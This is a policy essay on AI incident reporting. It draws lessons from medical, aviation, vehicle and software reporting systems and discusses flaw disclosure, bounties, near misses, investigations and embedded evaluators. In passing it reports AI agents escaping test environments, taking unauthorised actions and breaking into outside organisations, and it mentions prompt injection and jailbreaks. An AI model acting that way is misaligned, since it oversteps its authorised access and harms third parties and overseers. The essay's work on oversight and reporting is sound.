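Legal duties produce reports, but many come late. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers submit 90% of the reports in the FDA's central database because the law requires it. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 4.4 million manufacturers' reports from September 2019 to December 2022. According to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, 71% arrived within 30 days,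 9% took more than six months, and another 15% had missing or invalid dates. Three manufacturers accounted for over half of the late reports, which suggests that a regulator could greatly reduce late reporting by pursuing a few firms. The true delays may be longer, because the manufacturers themselves supplied the dates on which they became aware of each event.

### What reports on AI medical devices leave out

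The same American system already covers AI products that count as medical devices. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. Two products, one that identifies microbes and one that measures blood sugar through a phone app, accounted for 594 of the reports. These products may be no worse than the rest, because their manufacturers may report more diligently.

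The reports often don't show who noticed the problem. In 73% of them, nothing showed whether the original reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for medical devices in general. The reporter's occupation was missing from 30%, the date of the event from 32%, and the place from all of them. Some manufacturers had tried to fill these gaps. The maker of the blood sugar monitor recorded that one user refused to help it investigate, and another report describes several attempts to reach a user who never replied.

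The classifications were unreliable too. According to both reports filed as deaths, the device wasn't involved. In another case, a heart scan analysis wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent treatment, but the company traced the mistake to its human analyst, not its software.

More basically, a reporting form describes one patient, but some AI faults only show up across many patients. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that predicts an 80% chance of disease. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the prediction may still have been a good one, because one in five such patients should be healthy. But if the device predicts 80% for each of 100 patients and only 30 are ill, its predictions are clearly too high. No individual doctor would have had a reason to report this, but a hospital that compared predictions with outcomes would find the fault.

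A lack of reports in the database is therefore weak evidence that a device is safe. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched for American reports and European safety notices about 903 AI devices. They found none for 826, including 22 of the 43 devices that had been recalled. They matched records by product and manufacturer names, so they may have missed some, but about half is still a large share of recalled devices to be without a report or notice they could find.

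### Aviation: protection for people who report their own mistakes

Pilots have a reason to hide their errors, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, can suspend their licences. The FAA created the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) after a 1974 airline crash exposed a lack of information sharing, according to *NASA ASRS reports* by the pilots' association AOPA. The space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, runs the system.

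Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and climbs to another plane's altitude, but nobody is hurt. She reports it to NASA. An analyst, typically a current or former pilot or a retired controller or mechanic, reads the report, and NASA removes details that would identify her. The FAA promises not to ask for the report. NASA periodically publishes findings for the industry and the regulator.

The FAA may still learn of the climb from radar. It can then find that she broke a rule, but it will waive the penalty if she meets conditions that NASA lists. Her mistake must have been unintentional and must not show that she is unfit to fly. She must also have had no violation in the previous five years and have sent her report within 10 days. The scheme does not cover accidents or crimes. The regulation quoted in a NASA presentation (2021) lets the FAA use information about them for enforcement, and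 NASA forwards such reports to the authorities with the names still attached.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports since 1975, and Wei and Heim say that it has produced safety information unavailable elsewhere. NASA also runs a confidential system of the same design for American rail workers, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. An independent body to receive reports and a promise of confidentiality evidently aren't enough if companies don't want to take part.

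Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be keener than the railways. Developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. They also have almost no labour unions, which help run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes. The waiver wouldn't help the mother with the syrup, who has no licence to lose, but it might help a nurse who accepted a wrong dose or an engineer who left a monitor switched off. Even then, a scheme that excluded accidents would cover the near miss in which the grandmother read the label in time, but not the child's overdose.

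ASRS also depends on pilots knowing that something went wrong, as they usually do when a controller tells them they are at the wrong altitude. The nurse would have to discover that the dose was wrong before she could report that she had accepted it.

### Automated vehicles: why the most observant company looks worst

Carmakers have sometimes avoided reporting by disputing what counts as a defect. Wei and Heim write that manufacturers denied that defects existed or affected safety when the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, had unclear rules about which documents companies must hand over. One manufacturer later recalled its cars for the same problem NHTSA had identified.

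Under NHTSA's crash-reporting order of June 2021, a company can't withhold a report because it doubts that its system caused the crash. The order covers driverless cars and ordinary cars with driver assistance that can steer and control speed while a person supervises. A crash can be reportable if the system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before it, even if the driver had just taken over or another car was to blame. Under the version of June 2025, companies had five days to report the most serious crashes, such as those that killed somebody or sent somebody to hospital.

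A manufacturer can report a crash only if it knows about it. Some cars automatically send their manufacturer a signal after a collision, with a record of whether driver assistance was on. Other manufacturers depend on complaints, police reports and lawsuits. Two companies with equally safe cars might each have 100 reportable crashes in a year. If the first learns of 95 through automatic signals and the second learns of 30 from customers and lawyers, the first will appear to have about three times as many crashes.

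NHTSA's first summary, in June 2022, listed 392 crashes of cars with driver assistance. Teslas accounted for 273 of them, partly because they transmit crash data automatically. NHTSA warned readers not to compare manufacturers on these numbers, which were also not adjusted for how many cars each had on the road or how far people drove them.

Counts of AI incidents are likewise biased against developers that search their logs. The counts would be fairer if each company also had to state how many conversations or agent sessions it had, what share it monitored and how it monitored them.

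The 30-second rule is harder to copy because it relies on a crash being a physical event that happens at a known time and often sets off an airbag. Nothing comparable happens when a chatbot states the wrong dose of a drug. The rule would suit agents better, since a company could report every deleted database or unauthorised login while an agent was active, without first proving that the agent was at fault.

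### Software: reporting a flaw before it does harm

Software companies have long experience with outsiders who find faults. They usually handle them through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells the manufacturer privately and both delay publication until there is a correction. Suppose a researcher discovers that she can read strangers' appointments in a hospital booking program by changing a number in the web address. The procedure then goes roughly as follows:

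1. She sends the manufacturer a private report with the exact steps. If it doesn't answer, she can go to a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University.
2. The manufacturer follows her steps, confirms the flaw and judges how serious it is.
3. They agree on a publication date. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally allows 90 days, and the CERT Coordination Center 45.
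4. The manufacturer releases a correction and a public notice, usually with a number from a shared catalogue so that everyone can refer to the same flaw.
5. Hospitals install the correction.

The publication date lets the researcher put some pressure on a manufacturer that would rather do nothing. The delay before publication protects hospitals, because attackers could learn how to exploit the flaw from a public description.

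Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU to report flaws that attackers are already exploiting and severe incidents affecting a product's security. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for an exploited flaw, or within a month of the 72-hour notice for a severe incident. Reports go through one platform to a national security response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. A hospital that only uses the product has no reporting duty under these provisions. It is too early to tell whether companies comply.

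Older American laws offer some evidence that such duties can work and that their wording matters a good deal. Wei and Heim cite research finding that complaints of identity theft fell by about 10% on average after states made companies report data breaches to their attorneys general. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there didn't report a breach even when the thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by about 13%.

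Several proposals for reporting AI flaws follow the software procedure, but the second and fourth steps are harder with a language model. In the booking program, following the researcher's instructions exposes a stranger's appointment every time until the fault is properly corrected. A chatbot, however, might omit the question about the bottle in only 3% of conversations. An engineer who tries the researcher's prompt 20 times would then have a 54% chance of seeing nothing wrong and might reject a correct report. She would need about 99 tries for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. After retraining the model, she would need about 300 faultless tries to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1%, and those tries would cover only one wording of the prompt. A useful report about a chatbot therefore has to state how often the fault appeared and in how many tries.

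The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also wouldn't cover the overdose, because no attacker exploited anything. It might apply if someone planted text on a web page that made a hospital's agent send out patient records.

### Choosing a design when one model has many uses

Wei and Heim compare reporting systems from nine American industries along seven dimensions: the system's purpose, who reports to whom, which type of incident counts, whether harm must have occurred, whether reporting is compulsory, who learns the reporter's identity, and what happens afterwards. Applied to the systems above, some of these choices look like this:

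| System | Who mainly reports | Recipient | Compulsory? | Does it cover events without harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous drug reports | Health professionals, some patients | Drug safety authorities | Often not | Rarely |
| US medical devices | Manufacturers | Regulator | Yes | Yes, for dangerous malfunctions |
| ASRS | Pilots, controllers and other aviation workers | NASA | No | Yes, and it excludes accidents |
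| US automated vehicles | Manufacturers and operators | Regulator | Yes | No, there must be a crash |
| Coordinated vulnerability disclosure | Outside researchers | Manufacturer | No | Yes |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers | National response team and EU agency | Yes | Yes, if attackers are exploiting the flaw |

Wei and Heim find that compulsory reporting systems mostly apply to companies and severe harm and are used to hold someone responsible, while voluntary systems are more often used to learn from mistakes. A single system rarely does both well, because people are reluctant to report their own mistakes to an authority that can fine them. In one survey Wei and Heim cite, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports. But the question was hypothetical, and in García-Abeijon's review legal fears were a less common reason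 for not reporting than ignorance or lack of time. Legal protection would probably increase reporting, but a shorter form might increase it more.

All these systems also cover products whose purpose is roughly known. A blood sugar monitor measures blood sugar, and reports of its faults go to the medical device regulator. But the model behind the clinic's chatbot may also draft letters for a bank and write code for an airline. Wei and Heim think pesticides may be a closer comparison, since they harm farm workers, neighbours and people who eat the crops. Reports about pesticides come from poison centres, doctors, laboratories and state agencies, and pass from local to national bodies.

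Multiple reporting channels can work well. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA receives reports of 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife, and at least ten smaller sources supplement its main system. Air traffic staff contribute 7% of the reports and add details to another 7%. But a bird strike is hard to miss and the crew are professionals, so this rate applies to chatbots no more than the 6% for drugs does.

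Many channels can also leave people unsure where to report. In the US, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 cybersecurity reporting requirements, some of them duplicates. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center spares people this confusion by taking reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea through one contact point and passing each to the right agency. A similar office for AI would need to know which model a product used before it could alert the developer. The clinic could tell the office, but the mother might know only the name on the clinic's website.

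## Proposed institutions for sharing the work

The software industry's procedure for reporting flaws usually involves one manufacturer and one product. A flaw in a language model may affect several developers and thousands of products that run on their models. At present, many researchers who find a flaw report it to only one developer or don't report it at all. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, describes a procedure for such flaws that they and 32 co-authors proposed in 2025. Researchers would fill in a standard report, developers would promise not to sue them for testing in good faith, and a new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to everyone who needs it.

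### One flaw report from start to finish

Suppose a pharmacy student notices that a popular chatbot sometimes tells parents how much fever syrup to give without asking which strength they have. She writes a short program that asks the same question 400 times, and the fault appears in 12 of the answers.

She then fills in the standard report. It names the system and the time of the test, describes the fault and how to reproduce it, lists the policies the fault violates, and has tags that help the recipient decide how urgent the report is. Longpre and Appel also want reports to state how often a bad output appears. For example, 12 bad outputs in 400 tries is a rate of 3%, and the true rate probably lies between about 2% and 5%.

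The student sends the report to the centre, which forwards it to the chatbot's developer and to other developers whose models may have the same flaw. The centre can also send it to companies that build products on these models, hosting services and government agencies. Each developer asks its own model the question several hundred times. The centre sets a date for telling the public and considers requests for more time.

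The hardest step is finding the clinics. Companies build models into products without advertising it, so it is difficult, as Longpre and Appel admit, to list everyone who would benefit from a report. The centre would probably have to rely on each developer to warn its own business customers.

Sharing a report with more recipients also makes a leak more likely. If a jailbreak (a way of wording a request so that the model ignores its safeguards) works on five companies' models, an early leak could help attackers against all five. But nobody gains by exploiting the syrup error, and parents would benefit from hearing about it at once. The length of the delay should therefore depend on whether anyone could misuse the information.

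Models with public weights are a harder case because the developer can't see who runs them. The centre would send reports to model hubs, the websites where people download such models, and a hub could put a warning on the download page. But a clinic that copied the model last year may never revisit that page, and it would keep using the old version even if the developer published a better one. The clinic or its hosting company therefore has to monitor the model and check for warnings. Few small clinics could do this alone, which is a reason to pay a host to do it.

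Most of the cost would be staff time. If the centre received 200 reports a week and spent two hours on each, it would need ten full-time people who understood the subject. Software has had such coordinators for decades, but the AI centre was only an idea when Longpre and Appel described it. They and their co-authors came from 24 organisations, including Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face, so the idea has some support within the industry. Others came from HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which run reporting platforms and would stand to gain business.

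### Protection for the person who tests

The student's program may have broken the chatbot's terms of service, since such terms often prohibit automatic data collection. Longpre and Appel want developers to offer a safe harbour by publishing rules for testers and promising not to take legal action unless there is evidence that a tester broke them. They also want a reporting page where testers can stay anonymous and still answer the engineers' questions. Many companies offer only an email address for reports.

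A developer gives up very little by promising not to sue, since it would rarely want to bring these lawsuits. But the promise binds only the company that makes it. If the student had tested the chatbot on the clinic's website, the clinic could still have complained about 400 automated questions. Deployers would have to make the same promise, or the developer could require it in its contracts with them.

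### What AI bug bounties leave out

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who find faults. Longpre and Appel observe that developers who include AI systems in their bounties often accept only security flaws. OpenAI also opened a public bounty for safety problems in March 2026 (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI launches safety bug bounty for AI abuse risks*), and its staff can move reports between this programme and its older security bounty.

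| OpenAI programme | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Security Bug Bounty (public) | Security vulnerabilities | Harmful model behaviour that isn't a security vulnerability |
| Safety Bug Bounty (public) | Hijacked agents, exposure of OpenAI's proprietary information, threats to accounts and the platform | Jailbreaks with no demonstrable effect on safety or abuse |
| Bio Bounty Program (private) | "Universal" jailbreaks that defeat OpenAI's set of biological safety tests | Every other kind of fault |

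The exclusion of jailbreaks is limited. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* gives one example of an excluded jailbreak, which only makes a model use rude language or repeat information anyone could find with a search engine. ITPro reports in *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty program* that the company runs separate private campaigns for certain types of harm. One of these pays $50,000 for a universal biological jailbreak, up from $25,000, according to OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty*.

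A more important restriction is on reliability. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* reports that an attack that hijacks an agent must work at least half the time to qualify. This makes reports easy to check, because an engineer who tries such an attack five times has a 97% chance of seeing it work at least once. But it excludes an attack that works one time in ten, even though an attacker who put it on a web page that 10,000 agents read could hijack about 1,000 of them.

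The student's syrup report doesn't fit any of the main categories. OpenAI may still pay for other flaws if they lead directly to user harm and the company can take a discrete step to fix them. The wrong dose meets the first condition, but it meets the second only if engineers can fix it by adding an instruction to ask about the bottle, rather than by retraining the model. OpenAI would decide this case by case, so she couldn't know in advance whether she would be paid.

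Bounties are cheap for a large developer. A $50,000 reward is about a tenth of what OpenAI was spending each day to search its old logs. But bounties mostly attract people who know how to attack a system, and an ordinary user, such as a parent with a sick child, won't apply to a bounty programme.

### Mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares reporting in healthcare, transport and cybersecurity and concludes that a system with only one kind of report misses too much. It proposes a hybrid of three kinds. The law would require organisations to report certain incidents, usually to a government agency. Organisations and individuals could voluntarily report incidents that the legal duty doesn't cover. Members of the public, journalists and watchdog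 groups would have their own easy channel, which the paper calls citizen reporting.

The central government would set minimum contents for every report, and individual agencies could adapt them to their own field. A drug regulator might ask for the dose and a road regulator for the speed, but both would record the name of the AI system in the same way. Dixon and Frase draw this lesson from American hospitals. States adopted different versions of a common list of serious medical events, so the figures were hard to combine nationally.

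In the overdose case, the clinic would file a report with the conversation attached, and the mother could separately report what happened to her child. If both reports recorded the same system and date, an official could link the two.

Dixon and Frase leave out complaints that people make to a company about its own product. Most people with a faulty product go to the business that supplied it, so the mother would probably call the clinic and never use the public channel. The hybrid would work better if companies had to assess each complaint and pass on the serious ones, as American medical device makers must.

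Small deployers might reasonably object that they can't do this, since a clinic with four staff has nobody who can investigate a language model. Dixon and Frase want the mandatory duty to depend on the type and scale of harm and on who is involved, so that the burden stays proportionate. Lawmakers could exempt small deployers altogether, but would then hear little about faults that mainly affect small clinics. It seems better to require the clinic only to forward the conversation with a sentence about what happened, which takes ten minutes, and to leave the analysis to the developer.

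Dixon and Frase cite evidence that mandatory reporting in other sectors is associated with more reports, a better safety culture and fewer adverse events. Places that adopt such rules may already take safety more seriously, so this doesn't prove that the duty caused the improvement. When they wrote, the main AI incident databases in the United States depended on volunteers and private donations. California has since introduced both a duty for developers to report and a channel for the public, but only for critical safety incidents, so it has tried this combination on a very small part of the problem.

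### Near misses and internal tests

Most of the agents that broke into other organisations in 2026 did so during developers' own tests. GovAI points out that the public learned of these events from researchers, hacked companies, government evaluators and developers' announcements, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. In its September brief, Zaheed Kara recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

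The case for including near misses is that whether a fault does any harm often depends on luck. If an agent gets out of its test environment and finds nothing it can break into, the environment was just as weak as if the agent had hacked a hospital.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, wants the reporting of near misses to stay voluntary. It argued in a May 2026 issue brief that broad duties produce so many reports that officials overlook the serious ones, and that companies interpret vague definitions differently. The Forum's members have an interest in this argument because they would have to write the reports, but they are right that there would be many. At Gusto, which uses Anthropic's automatic check on coding agents, about one session in ten included a blocked action. If every block counted as a near miss, a million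 sessions would produce about 100,000 reports.

Lighter reporting could solve much of this problem. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, suggest letting companies report periodically and combine anonymised cases. A developer could send a quarterly count of blocked actions and write an individual report only when an agent got past one of its controls. Officials would then read perhaps a few dozen individual reports a year, and the counts would show whether blocks were becoming more common.

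The Forum's voluntary alternative has existed since March 2025, when its members agreed to share information about exploitable flaws, threats to their models and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum says the agreement has led to concrete improvements at member companies. Outsiders can't easily check this because, as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) notes, details of how the agreement works in practice are unclear. The agreement doesn't include clinics or their patients, and even if it did, its narrow scope would exclude most everyday errors.

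Arnold and Llerena make the strongest argument for covering internal use. A developer is usually the first to use its own best model, often with fewer safeguards than customers get, so the most dangerous behaviour may appear before any deployer or user is involved. They also object to the definition of a critical safety incident that current reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois share. If nobody was hurt, the duty to report depends on questions about deception and catastrophic risk that often only an investigation could answer, but the report is supposed to come before the investigation.

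Arnold and Llerena would require a report when an event is likely to change what officials know about the risks. Examples include unexpected behaviour, an advanced ability in biology or hacking, and a failed safeguard. This criterion seems sensible, but a company could avoid reporting by claiming that nothing had surprised it. A regulator would need to turn the criterion into a list of concrete events, such as any unauthorised connection from a test environment to the internet, and update the list as models change. Arnold and Llerena therefore want agencies to have the power to write such rules.

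### Investigators, and the records they need

A report usually contains only what the company knows and chooses to write. Existing state laws require little more than a date and a short summary, according to Arnold and Llerena. GovAI therefore recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Dixon and Frase had already proposed a permanent investigation agency, partly because the findings of American transport accident boards have led to better safety rules. ExecutiveGov reports that in September 2026 Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill to create a five-member federal board that would investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging risks from AI.

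So far, outside investigators of AI incidents have needed the developer's consent. OpenAI, for example, let METR and Redwood Research study the agents that attacked Hugging Face. GovAI credits such inquiries with concrete lessons but thinks their limited scope left important questions open. A board with the power to demand records could choose its own questions. Markey's board would have no regulatory power, so someone else would have to make the developer act on its findings. GovAI wants developers to write a plan for correcting each failure, and wants a later check that they carried it out. It also wants the lessons to reach the rest of the industry.

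Investigators also need to know whose agent it was. Hugging Face couldn't tell which company ran the agents that had attacked it, and GovAI asks for more reliable attribution. In one simple method, each developer would give a neutral office the internet addresses its test agents use, and a victim could ask the office to check for a match. This would fail if the agent had come through somebody else's hacked server. Labelling customers' agents in a similar way would raise a privacy problem, since websites could use the labels to track the people who sent the agents.

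Records can disappear before anyone asks for them. GovAI wants the law to specify what data developers must preserve. Victims can lose their records too. The Mitiga executive writes in TechRadar that organisations typically keep their access logs for 90 days, but OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, and Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. A victim that kept logs for 90 days would have had about a week to check those from the breach in the first case, and would already have lost them in the second.

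Storage is the main difficulty in keeping records of test runs, but privacy is the greater concern when the records are customers' conversations. MeriTalk reports that participants in NIST's workshop saw a conflict between preserving prompts and outputs as evidence and protecting the sensitive information in them. A developer that kept every conversation for years in case of an incident would accumulate a large amount of private information, including details of customers' health and marriages.

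A reasonable compromise would be to delete ordinary conversations after a short period but preserve the relevant ones as soon as somebody reports a problem. The mother with the fever syrup suspects the chatbot within days, so even a 30-day period would preserve her conversation. If a person followed bad dietary advice for six months before reporting it, the original conversation would already be deleted. A longer period would help her, but it would also reduce the privacy of millions of people who never have a problem.

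### When a report can become evidence in court

An honest report may help a later victim sue the company that wrote it, so companies have a reason to disclose as little as possible. GovAI recommends pilot schemes that give a safe harbour to companies that report early and candidly. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that companies will share less if doing so exposes them to penalties or lawsuits.

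In the United States, companies can already use legal privilege to keep communications with their lawyers out of court. Frances Green, writing in the National Law Review, advises companies to preserve that privilege by conducting incident investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. This is ordinary legal advice, but if every developer follows it, victims, regulators and other developers may never see the fullest explanation of an incident.

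A safe harbour could keep a developer's report out of court while still allowing the underlying facts to be used as evidence. Suppose a developer discovers the syrup error and reports it the next day. The mother's lawyer couldn't use the report in court, but he could still demand the conversation log and sue over the child's injury. A regulator could reduce the developer's fine because it came forward. Arlen and Kraakman's theory of corporate penalties supports such a reduction but not full immunity.

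The mother's lawyer would have to pay an expert to work out what the developer had already explained in writing. Whether the protection justifies this expense depends on how many more reports it brings in, and nobody knows that for AI. A pilot is a sensible way to find out, provided it records the number of reports both before and after the promise.

### The October 2026 practices

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten practices for companies that train or evaluate highly capable agents. Three of them concern reporting. As Green summarises them, a developer should:

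- notify every organisation whose systems its agent compromised or exploited, including those the agent only passed through on its way to another target, and share timelines and transcripts with their security staff
- meet its legal reporting duties and then voluntarily tell special offices at NIST and the NSA about control incidents and near misses, including why the agent acted as it did
- share information with the public where this is appropriate or the law requires it

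The agencies recommend taking this last step "as early as feasible", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

Most of this would have helped in the 2026 cases. Services Australia would have received a notice and a transcript, and officials would have had an explanation of both the message boards and the break-in. The extra work for a developer is moderate, because it needs the same timeline for its own repairs.

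The practices are voluntary, so companies can ignore them. Green still expects them to become a benchmark and the new definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. If she is right, a developer that failed to notify a victim might have to explain to a judge why it did not follow published government advice. Congress could also make some of the practices mandatory. A Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, though this would protect the Pentagon more directly than a hacked hospital.

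The executive in TechRadar complains that the agencies wrote for developers and neglected the organisations that agents affect. By his own count, agents probably took unauthorised actions in more than 80 incidents during training or evaluation, compared with roughly 30 that four developers disclosed between July and October. About half reached somebody outside the company, and none of the outsiders he lists was training or evaluating an agent at the time.

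His complaint is partly unfair, since the agencies tell developers to notify victims. But a notice is of limited use to an organisation that doesn't know what to do with it. The agencies advise a developer to cancel any passwords and access keys under its own control that the agent obtained. The victim has to cancel its own and search for anything the agent left behind, such as a new account or a published software package. He advises organisations to keep their logs where an agent can't alter them and to make sure developers can find the right person to contact. ExecutiveGov reports that later phases of the work may address agents further, so guidance for affected organisations may follow.

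### Terms in the contract

A deployer can ask for notice of incidents in its contract with the developer, without waiting for a new law. According to ExecutiveGov, participants in NIST's workshop wanted contracts to include incident notification, audit rights and commitments to preserve evidence. They had noticed that model providers, resellers and cloud companies often hold the records and the power to correct a fault, and that purchasing arrangements can keep a customer from getting information during an incident.

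A useful contract for the clinic might contain four promises. The developer would warn the clinic within 24 hours of finding a fault that could affect medical advice, announce changes to the model before making them, and preserve the records of a conversation when the clinic reported a problem. In return, the clinic would forward complaints about wrong answers within a day. Unlike a general appeal to shared responsibility, these terms specify who must act and when.

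Such terms need no new institution and cost little apart from lawyers' time and the staff to honour them. A large hospital group can probably negotiate them, but a clinic with four staff will have to accept the developer's standard terms, so its protection depends on what bigger customers have demanded. Governments buy a lot of software and could insist on these terms when they do, in the hope that developers would then find it simpler to offer them to everyone.

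Contracts do not help people who are not party to them. Hugging Face had no agreement with OpenAI about runaway test agents, and the mother has no contract entitling her to be told about a fault in the clinic's chatbot. If the model's weights are public, there may be no supplier who has promised anything beyond a licence.

### Telling the provider and the authority together

Contracts usually require the clinic to report only to the developer. EU law also requires a report to the authority, but after a serious incident the clinic must inform the system's provider first. A simple improvement would be a single form that goes to both at the same time.

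The first notice could be short. In the Irish hospital case, the pharmacist would enter the name of the dosing tool, the time of the error, the harm to the child and whether the tool was still in use. The provider would add its technical findings to the same file later. Because the authority would already have the hospital's account, the provider couldn't influence what the hospital first wrote down.

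The Frontier Model Forum warns that reports will be unreliable if lawmakers expect a full analysis by a short deadline. A four-line notice avoids this problem. Arnold and Llerena also suggest a simple notice, followed by a thorough report once the emergency is over. The authority would receive some false alarms, but it could wait for the provider's findings unless patients were still in danger. American hospitals already give double notice after deaths involving medical devices. To do the same, the EU would mainly need a shared online form and a rule about who may see it.

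### Evaluators inside the laboratory

All these arrangements depend on someone noticing the problem. In developers' own tests, often only the staff can do so. Some OpenAI staff noticed a problem in May 2026, but the information did not reach anyone who could stop the tests. An embedded evaluator works inside the company, with access to its training runs and logs, but answers to another organisation. Such an evaluator could have read the same alerts as the staff and taken them to a senior manager or an authority.

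The October practices recommend that developers work with independent auditors and evaluators, who would assess the developers' controls and methods of detecting incidents. Even occasional outside reviews can be useful, as METR's inquiry at Anthropic was.

Longpre and Appel distinguish contracted evaluators from researchers who have no contract with the developer. An embedded evaluator would normally have a contract. She would know far more than an outside researcher, but the company could end her access, and after a year of working alongside the engineers she might also hesitate to embarrass them. Her terms of work matter more than where she works. At a minimum, she should be able to report a serious incident to an authority without the company's permission, and the company shouldn't be able to dismiss her for it. It would also help if someone other than the company paid her, such as a fund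 to which all large developers contributed.

The developer would have to give outside evaluators access to valuable secrets, and there may not be enough qualified people to do the work. A small group of evaluators also can't read everything, so they would rely on the company's monitors to flag what they should review. Their first job should probably be to test those monitors, for instance by planting a forbidden action in a training run and timing how long a report of it takes to reach a person who can stop the run.
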